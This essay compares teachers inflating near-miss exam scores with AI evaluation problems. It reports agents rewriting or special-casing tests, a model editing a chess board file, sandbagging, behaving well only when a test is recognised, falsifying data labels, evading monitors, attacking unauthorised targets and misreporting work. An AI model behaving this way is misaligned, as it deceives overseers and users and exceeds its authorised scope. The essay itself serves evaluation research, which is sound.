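Graders rarely raise every score that falls just below a pass mark. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) measured how often they raised such scores on New York's Regents Examinations, which students have to pass to graduate from high school. During most of the period studied, students needed 55 out of 100 for a basic diploma and 65 for a more prestigious one, and teachers at the student's own school graded the papers. Under state guidelines, teachers were to score mathematics and science papers a second time if the first result was between 60 and 64.

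Dee and colleagues analysed 1.6 million first attempts at core-subject exams by about 515,000 New York City students between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores away from the cutoffs and used it to predict how many students would get each score near a cutoff. Fewer students than predicted scored just below a cutoff, and more scored at or just above it. The researchers estimate that teachers inflated 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams. Stanford Graduate School of Education reports that history students were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64, and English students five times as likely.

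Honest second marking would have corrected errors in both directions, but these corrections only went up and, when the scoring rules allowed it, usually stopped at the cutoff, so it can't explain this pattern. Students couldn't have aimed for exactly 65 either, because only the graders had the charts that turned raw points into final scores. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important cutoffs, but the state graded those tests centrally, and their scores showed no jump.

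Teachers seem to have altered scores more readily when it was easy. Inflation was more common in English and social studies, where essays leave room for judgement, than in mathematics and science, which rely more on multiple-choice questions. Scores on a June 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions still showed jumps at the cutoffs, though smaller ones than on similar exams. On the English exam, one extra essay point usually added four points to the final score, so a student with 61 needed one generous decision and a student with 60 needed two. Judging by the scores, teachers were apparently more reluctant to lift a 60. Dee and colleagues add that the exams varied too little within each subject to test this explanation formally.

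The teachers gained little by inflating scores. They inflated 60% of near misses before the federal and city accountability systems began, and 42% afterwards. Schools that missed their federal targets inflated 44%, the same as schools that met them. In a randomised experiment, schools offered bonuses based partly on Regents results inflated 41%, compared with 44% in the other schools. Inflation tended to persist in a department if the same teachers stayed. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

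The share of near misses that became passes varied widely between schools, from 24% at the 10th percentile to 56% at the 90th. Lowering the official pass mark would have given near-miss students the same treatment at every school.

Two reforms ended the practice. After the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* published analyses of the suspicious scores in February 2011, the state told schools in May to stop re-scoring papers just below the cutoffs. The city then tried central grading at some schools before extending it to all.

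| Exam date | Near misses inflated, schools that joined the 2012 trial | Near misses inflated, other schools |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | 73% | 62% |
| June 2011, after the ban on re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| June 2012, central grading in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| June 2013, central grading everywhere | none detectable | none detectable |

The 2012 comparison is good evidence that central grading removed what remained after the ban, because the other schools barely changed that year. It can't show whether central grading would have been enough without the ban.

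The researchers also used the reforms to estimate how an inflated score affected a student. It raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10. Most students who narrowly failed after the reforms studied the material again and retook the exam, and some did much better. An inflated pass reduced the chance of a retake within two years by 70 percentage points, so score inflation often replaced further study.

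### AI agents facing impossible tasks

An AI agent that writes software can often run automated tests on its work before submitting it. If the work fails and the agent can also edit the tests, it is in a similar position to a teacher holding a paper with a failing mark of 64, because it has access to the result and can change it.

The temptation to alter the score is easiest to study when honest success is out of reach. In February 2025, TIME reported an experiment by Palisade Research in which AI models played chess against Stockfish, a far stronger program. In one game it was losing, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces, and Stockfish resigned.

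*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a systematic test of this kind. The researchers took programming tasks from two benchmarks and changed the automated tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions imply 2. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent that follows these rules always fails, so any agent that passes has cheated.

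OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve large existing programs, when the researchers had changed a single expected answer, and 54% when they had added a test that contradicted another. On shorter, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents rewrote the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned whatever it required, or that counted how often the test had run and changed the answer accordingly. In one case GPT-5 created a value that the computer would treat as equal to any text.

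These rates changed sharply with the conditions, even though honest success remained impossible throughout.

| Change in conditions | Models | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones (short problems) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| An option to flag the task for a human and stop (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same option (SWE-bench) | o3 | 49% | 12% |
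| Several submissions in place of one (SWE-bench) | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The option to stop gave the agents an accepted way to give up. Without it, they had to continue for a fixed number of turns while receiving reports that their work had failed. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so it does not remove the problem for every model. Allowing several submissions helped honest work too, raising the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

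Blocking access was more reliable. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code tailored to the tests. AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, where agents could give plausible excuses such as compatibility with older software.

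More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Agents were also more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task if the original was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs time to understand a complicated program even if it is only looking for a shortcut. Skill can therefore make both manipulation and honest work easier, which weakens the assumption that strong candidates have less reason to cheat.

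Even if a model often cheats on impossible tasks, most of its passes on an ordinary benchmark may be honest. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, that a model cheats on 54% of those, and that it honestly solves 60% of the rest. Cheating accounts for 2.7 percentage points of its 59.7% score, or fewer than one pass in 20. The effect of cheating depends on how often the opportunity arises, as with near misses in an exam.

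More recent models differ widely in how often they reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of completing the task. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) measures this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which launched on 1 December 2026 and publishes independent safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%.

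With only 25 scenarios, a small difference in cheating rates could come from a single scenario. If all scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. The gap between 4% and 60% is far too large for one scenario to explain. Models that recognise a scenario as a test may also behave differently in ordinary work.

In October 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, another measure of cheating. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%. The next lowest was 39%, and Gemini had 75% and Grok 78%. A model's cheating rate depends on the conditions it is tested in, but Opus 5.5 cheated far less than the Grok and Gemini models on both tests.

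Training may explain part of the difference between models. According to Gray Swan's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, models often pick up reward hacking in training. If the reward depends only on a check, a model may learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. The developer then acts as the examiner, and the model meets the same kind of pass mark repeatedly. If cheating is the easier way to pass, training makes it more common. Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day and even a low rate adds up to frequent dishonesty.

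## Dangerous-capability tests, where passing means scoring low

An AI company whose model does well on a test of hacking or virology may have to delay its release, restrict who can use it and pay for extra monitoring. The companies set these consequences for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relied on what Anthropic (2026) calls if-then commitments. These require the company to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to help build better AI.

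Many of these thresholds are described in words, but the tests produce numbers. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, assesses this with four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, because OpenAI suspects that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles. Each test has an "indicative threshold" taken from human experts' performance. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a success.

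| Test | Questions | Mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI observed that three of the four adjusted scores were above their marks and decided to treat Astra as High "precautionarily". It added that laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

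How an examiner combines several tests can matter more than any single mark. Suppose a model's true capability is above the mark on four tests, but it has an independent 31% chance of scoring below the mark on each. The model would go without safeguards 1% of the time if one high score is enough to trigger them, and 77% of the time if all four scores must be high.

The marks are estimates too. The 54% mark for published protocols is the 80th percentile of 19 scientists' scores. If such scientists' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mark has a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the noise in a model's score on the 108 questions. An error in the mark makes passing easier, or harder, for every later model, whereas the noise in scores varies from model to model.

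### Why scores come out too low

Most ordinary flaws in a dangerous-capability test lower the score, which helps the model pass. A model may be unlucky with the questions, lack the right tools, run out of time or refuse to answer. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what Astra can do, and notes that better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more.

A high score is harder to explain away than a low one, because a model that breaks into a system has shown that it can. The main exception is a test whose answers the model has already seen. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where models must turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, though, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

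On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra reaches the mark depends on how its refusals are scored. Its raw score corresponds to 38 right answers out of 60, and counting refusals as successes adds 16. The mark is 48, so Astra would reach it if it got 10 of those 16 right. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra on biology, leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

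Even a score of zero can be uninformative. In a test OpenAI has since retired, Astra had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. It scored 0%, although picking one at random would succeed 20% of the time. Nobody had told the model that exactly one of the five was right, so the score may reflect how it interpreted the task more than its ability to identify the right protein.

These errors can add up. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a mark of 60%, and a model with good tools would average 66%, so it ought to trigger safeguards. The noise in its score is about 5 points. The next table shows the chance that the model still scores below 60%, if each test uses new questions. Each row adds a source of error to those in the row above.

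| Source of error | Average score | Below the mark on one test | On the average of five | On the highest of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck only | 66% | 12% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| Weaker tools, costing 5 points | 61% | 42% | 33% | 1% |
| Refusals, costing 4 more | 57% | 73% | 91% | 20% |
| Deliberate underperformance, costing 10 more | 47% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |

Averaging five tests almost eliminates the lucky pass in the first row. In the third row, it makes the wrong verdict more likely, because averaging reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged.

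### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag when instructed to. The company concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. These findings don't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to, but they weaken any safety argument that depends on a low score.

A dispute about a later version shows how hard it is to settle the question from scores. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own biology tests for the High threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, notes that outside testers disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts judged the model weak at devising threats. Mowshowitz's best explanation is that the model detected that it was being evaluated and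 was less inclined to do well, deliberately or not. That is possible, particularly since OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in this version. But the testers may also have measured different skills, and a slight fall on a few short tests could be noise.

### More attempts make the test stricter

Counting only a model's highest score from several attempts makes a dangerous-capability test harder to pass, because the model must stay below the mark every time. On a leaderboard, the same practice makes a model look better than it is. The formula for repeated attempts is the same in both cases, with the wanted and unwanted results swapped.

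Counting the best attempt also measures the danger better, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. On ExploitBench, a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts achieves complete control over what the program runs. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long attack scenarios, and the model solved nine at least once, though its average success rate was only 59%. A rule based only on the average would have made the model seem much less dangerous than it is in the hands of someone who can retry.

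A strict rule also fails more models that are truly below the mark. With noise of 5 and a mark of 60, a model that averages 55 passes a single test 84% of the time, but only 42% of the time if the highest of five scores counts. OpenAI makes a milder choice of this kind when it tests for Critical biological capability, by also testing a version of the model trained not to refuse. It reports scores for both versions on three of the current tests. The version trained not to refuse did worse than the released one on a protein test (0.35 against 0.40). It did slightly better on a coronavirus test (0.45 against 0.42) and on a test of predicting viral mutations (12.58 against 13.13, where lower is better), so removing refusals doesn't always improve the score. Neither version reached the mark on any of the three.

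### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic said its thresholds had turned out less clear than it expected, because its models now know enough biology to do well on most tests it can run quickly and easily. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but the same tests don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

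The ambiguity arises because laboratory knowledge is necessary for causing harm but may not be sufficient. Suppose that 99% of models that could really help a novice build a weapon do well on a quick test, and so do 80% of models that couldn't. A poor result then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 20, while a good result multiplies them by only 1.24. Such a test can clear weak models for years, then become almost useless once most models do well on it.

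Adding questions would make these scores more precise, but it would still be unclear what the test measures. Anthropic looked for stronger evidence by supporting an extensive trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so readers can't judge whether the trial found little benefit from AI help or was too small to detect one.

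### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

For cybersecurity, OpenAI had to compare Astra with two conditions, either of which is enough for a Critical rating:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets.

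OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that the experts later found lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it found a way to get from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

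Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are weak evidence of inability, because a model with a 35% chance of solving each challenge would fail all seven about 5% of the time.

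Later evidence on the second condition comes from Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, which describes a simulated company network that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 full attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a model needs at least a 76% chance per attempt to have even a 5% chance of succeeding on all 11. However, nobody was actively defending the network, and a technical error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended.

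OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and luck in the scores had little to do with that. On Irregular's 226 challenges, Astra scored 23 percentage points higher than Sol, while the standard error of Astra's score was about 3 points. The uncertain step was deciding how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI's own experts had reported attacks on two such systems, and Irregular had reported none on the best-protected targets, so a company that wanted a lenient reading could have found one. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, although a Critical rating isn't entirely a disadvantage, because it also advertises how powerful a model is.

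### Two models on either side of a mark

GPT-6 Astra did not reach High for self-improvement. It solved 78% of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI judged this score below its indicative threshold. With so few tasks, one more solution adds 2.4 points, and the standard error is about 6.5 points.

In November 2026, OpenAI released two models that fell on either side of this threshold. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below it in its system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that count towards this rating from "additional informational assessments". Mowshowitz lists five tests in two stages. The initial stage covers finding the causes of failed experiments and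 writing fast low-level programs for OpenAI's chips. The secondary stage covers training a small language model quickly, improving an existing one, and competing in machine-learning contests.

The two models look closer on some tests than on others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Sol within 0.5 points of Astra on a programming benchmark. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's test of recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra took control in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%. Mowshowitz sees very little difference between them on OpenAI's general index of capability, but substantial differences on several other tests. Sol could therefore be nearly as good as Astra at programming but clearly worse at AI research.

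A short test can't reliably separate two models whose true success rates are close. If the mark were 80%, the noise 6.5 points and the true rates 78% and 82%, each model would have a 38% chance of scoring on the wrong side of the mark. Combining five tests makes such errors less likely, but someone has to decide how much each test should count.

Sol gained little from staying below High in this one category. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to both.

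### Safeguards without proof

Both companies have sometimes applied safeguards before they could show that a model had crossed a threshold. According to text preserved by ConductAtlas, OpenAI said when it released GPT-5 in 2025 that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it took a precautionary approach. Anthropic also introduced the relevant safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

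Astra's cybersecurity rating went through both stages. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the threshold.

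If a company must rule out danger, it no longer benefits from noise, because a noisier test requires a lower score. Suppose the mark is 60 and a company can skip the safeguards only if its model scores so low that a model exactly at the mark would score that low just 5% of the time. The score must then be below about 44 if the noise is 10, or below about 52 if the noise is 5.

| True capability | Noise | Avoids safeguards by scoring below 60 | Avoids safeguards if the score must rule out 60 |
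|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 10 | 31% | 2% |
| 65 | 5 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 45 | 10 | 93% | 44% |
| 45 | 5 | over 99% | 91% |

Under the ordinary pass mark, a noisy test helps the developer of a dangerous model, which may pass by luck. A stricter rule, under which the score must rule out danger, makes such passes rare and gives the developer of a harmless model a strong reason to pay for a more accurate test. But it doesn't protect against bias. If weak tools or deliberate underperformance take 15 points off the score of a model with a true capability of 65, the model still passes the stricter rule 64% of the time with noise of 5.

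Precaution also has drawbacks for users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and monitoring its tool use takes significant computing power. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the default restrictions again with GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks.

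Anthropic also describes a political problem. It could act on its own uncertainty, but that uncertainty gave it only a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act too. This was one reason it moved towards broader risk reports.

The companies still choose and replace the tests, set the marks, decide when doubt warrants precaution, and judge whether their safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI, for example, is retiring two of its three earlier tests for Critical biological capability and has added three new ones. It says that setting marks for the new tests is difficult, and it set preliminary ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

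Astra scored below the mark on all four of the current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology. Astra came closest to the mark in predicting whether altered virus shells would package properly, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. The choice of the 1,100 test sequences would usually move such a score by only about 0.02, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. A modest error in the mark, or a better way of prompting the model, could matter more.

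A low score is worth most to a company when the next level of safeguards would be expensive or doesn't yet exist. OpenAI is still preparing its safeguards for Critical biological capability. Anthropic found its existing safeguards affordable but warned that those it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining its higher safeguards to be easy to meet would have undermined the intent of the policy.

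## Behaviour tests that decide whether a model is released

A model that can break into well-protected systems may still be safe to release if it attacks only what its user has authorised it to attack. Developers therefore also run behaviour tests, which are meant to measure alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Under OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied GPT-6 Astra, an alignment test can block a model even from internal use. A developer can drop a rejected candidate or train it further, then test the next one. Over many candidates, the tests filter which models reach users.

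### How a filter can favour the wrong models

Suppose a developer produces 100 candidate models. Ninety are sound, meaning they behave as well in ordinary work as in a test. They fail a release test 30% of the time, because instructions can be ambiguous, graders can be strict and even a sound model makes mistakes. The other ten are conditional models, which behave well only when they recognise a test. They nearly always recognise one and then take no risks, so they pass 99% of the time.

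On average, 63 sound models and 9.9 conditional ones pass a single test. Conditional models were 10% of the candidates but are 14% of those that pass. If the developer requires passes on three independent tests, about 31 sound models and 9.7 conditional ones remain, and the conditional share rises to 24%. After k tests,

conditional models per sound model = (10/90) × (0.99/0.70)^k

Each test multiplies the ratio of conditional to sound models by 1.41, so after seven tests conditional models outnumber sound ones. If the developer takes candidates in random order and releases the first that passes, the chance that the released model is conditional equals the share of conditional models among those that pass.

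The increase comes entirely from sound models that fail. A sound model that passes 70% of the time has an average score about half a standard deviation of the noise above the pass mark. Halving the noise raises its pass rate to 85%, and halving the noise again raises it to 98%.

| Chance that a sound model passes each test | Conditional share after 1 test | After 3 tests | After 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
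| 70% | 14% | 24% | 78% |
| 85% | 11% | 15% | 34% |
| 98% | 10% | 10% | 11% |

When sound models almost always pass, extra tests hardly change the mix of models that pass. More accurate tests can't push the share of conditional models much below the original 10%, because those models pass anyway. To lower it further, the developer needs a test that these models don't recognise, or evidence from ordinary use.

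The example also assumes that the noise in each test is independent. If one strict grader fails the same 27 sound models every time, the second and third tests remove no more of them, and the conditional share stays at about 14%. Sound models may also recognise tests, and if that makes them equally careful, they too pass 99% of the time and the share stays at 10%.

The example leaves out models that misbehave openly, whether or not they recognise a test. A release test is best at catching these. If there are 60 sound models, 10 conditional ones and 30 openly bad ones that pass 10% of the time, one test raises the sound share from 60% to 77%. Two more tests lower it to 68%, because by then almost no openly bad models are left to remove, but sound models continue to fail. Nobody knows how many real candidates are conditional, if any are, so these figures show only how the filter works.

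### The test built after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had breached its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI then built a new behaviour test for the kind of problem that led to the incident.

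The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model attacks an authorised target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI put a second flag, a decoy known as a honeypot, in the software around the test, outside the authorised target. Taking it requires about as much effort as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems, but a well-behaved model should leave it alone however often its honest attempts fail. The model has a strong incentive to take the decoy because the assigned problems are so hard that GPT-6 Astra solved them in only 1.3% of runs.

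In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The Astra system card gives Sol a rate of 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, so the 48% probably comes from a different setting.

OpenAI reports the result in percentages without giving the number of runs. There were probably several hundred, because Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test, and one case in fewer than 400 would round to at least 0.3%. Luck therefore doesn't plausibly explain the gap between the models. Even in only 20 runs, a model that attacked the decoy 48% of the time would have about one chance in 500,000 of never attacking it.

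However, the hundreds of runs all use the same two planted services as temptations, so anything unusual about those services affects every run. OpenAI accepts that the result provides limited evidence about other tasks, and that observing no attacks doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI clarified that it had not built honeypots into Astra's training to prepare the model for this test or to reproduce the incident. The training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise in other tasks, and the test checks whether the effect carries over to an unfamiliar opportunity. OpenAI states that it built two of its other tests after Astra had finished training, but it says only that the honeypot test came after the incident.

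Astra also did better than Sol on other tests in the system card. The first three rows give results at maximum reasoning effort.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a monitor that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
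| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

These scenarios differ enough that Astra probably hadn't just learned one trick. Yet the two models ranked in the opposite order in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Help Net Security reports that, with safeguards off, Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of simulated runs and Sol in 6.3%.

The wording of the task greatly affected how often Astra attacked. In one comparison, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The honeypot's boundary was also unstated, so Astra did not reliably respect one unstated boundary because it respected another. Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. A developer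 using only one of the two tests would have reached a different conclusion about which model behaved better depending on which test it chose.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or carelessly because it thinks nothing in the environment is real. OpenAI compares such results to those from a test the model has seen in training.

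The effect on a score is easy to calculate in the extreme case of a model that never misbehaves when it recognises a test:

measured misbehaviour = misbehaviour when unaware × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never in tests it recognises. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 5% if it recognises half of its tests and 1% if it recognises 90% of them. The measured rate falls by four percentage points without any change in how the model treats users.

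Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This method misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down, and it can't prove that awareness changed what the model did.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Because Astra so often recognised the tests, and Apollo had only three days for its work, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

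OpenAI tried to make the test harder to distinguish from real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, its programming tool, and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step while another AI model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the cases are rare and independent events, the standard error of the difference is √(34 + 73) ≈ 10. The gap of 39 is almost four times that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

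Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model wrote about a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Written awareness therefore doesn't account for the improvement, though unwritten awareness might. To check the simulation's realism, OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. Sol wrongly chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

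Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. This is one researcher's suspicion, but it has some support, because Astra can sandbag when instructed to.

### Training that favours pleasing the grader

A developer can produce a conditional model without intending to. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the ones that a grader scores highly more likely. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that aims to help users and one that aims to please the grader earn the same reward. Training can separate them only where the two aims conflict, and in those cases the reward favours the model that pleases the grader.

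More varied training may not help. With 100 training attempts in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward 100 times. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 50 environments, that trick can earn reward only twice, while the habit of working out what the grader wants can still earn it on every attempt. Careful work could also earn reward in every environment, so this doesn't make grader-pleasing inevitable. But it suggests that varied training, which developers use to make good behaviour carry over to new situations, can make an unwanted strategy carry over too.

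The evidence from GPT-6 Astra's training is mixed. OpenAI tracked how often the model's chain of thought contained reasoning about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored, which the company calls metagaming. The rate rose slightly during training, by amounts that varied between sets of tasks. In the finished model it was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning about a grader does not necessarily lead to acting to please one, so OpenAI separately counts cases in which such reasoning seems to have led to the behaviour under test.

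### GPT-6.1 Astra is shelved

On 28 September 2026, less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned for October. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

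The model had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that it was less prone to "laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard (NDTV Profit). Persistence and overreach may be connected, since a model that gives up less readily has more chances to exceed a limit. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports Jain's remark that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work.

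Jain described the bar in words, without saying how far short the model fell or how noisy its results were. OpenAI's other releases don't point to a simple rule either. Just after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives the new model's failure rate on a safety test of computer use as 4.3%, far below the 17.4% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, but above GPT-6 Astra's 2.4%. OpenAI therefore didn't require every new model to match its best-behaved one.

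OpenAI had not always required a model to behave at least as well as its predecessor. It reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model was more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, and released it anyway. The company says it has strengthened its alignment requirements since the Hugging Face incident, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed a test that an earlier model with similar faults would have passed.

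OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model, the version before reinforcement learning, further and use it for later GPT-6 models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as a normal part of development.

### GPT-6.2 Astra is released

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, together with GPT-6.2 Sol. Whether or not it grew out of the shelved model's base, it was the next Astra model to reach the public. thezvi quotes the main alignment findings from its system card, which take GPT-6 Astra as the point of comparison:

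- Both new models performed similarly on most alignment tests, particularly those that involve long tasks with tools.
- Both were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported their work.
- Both were less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse.
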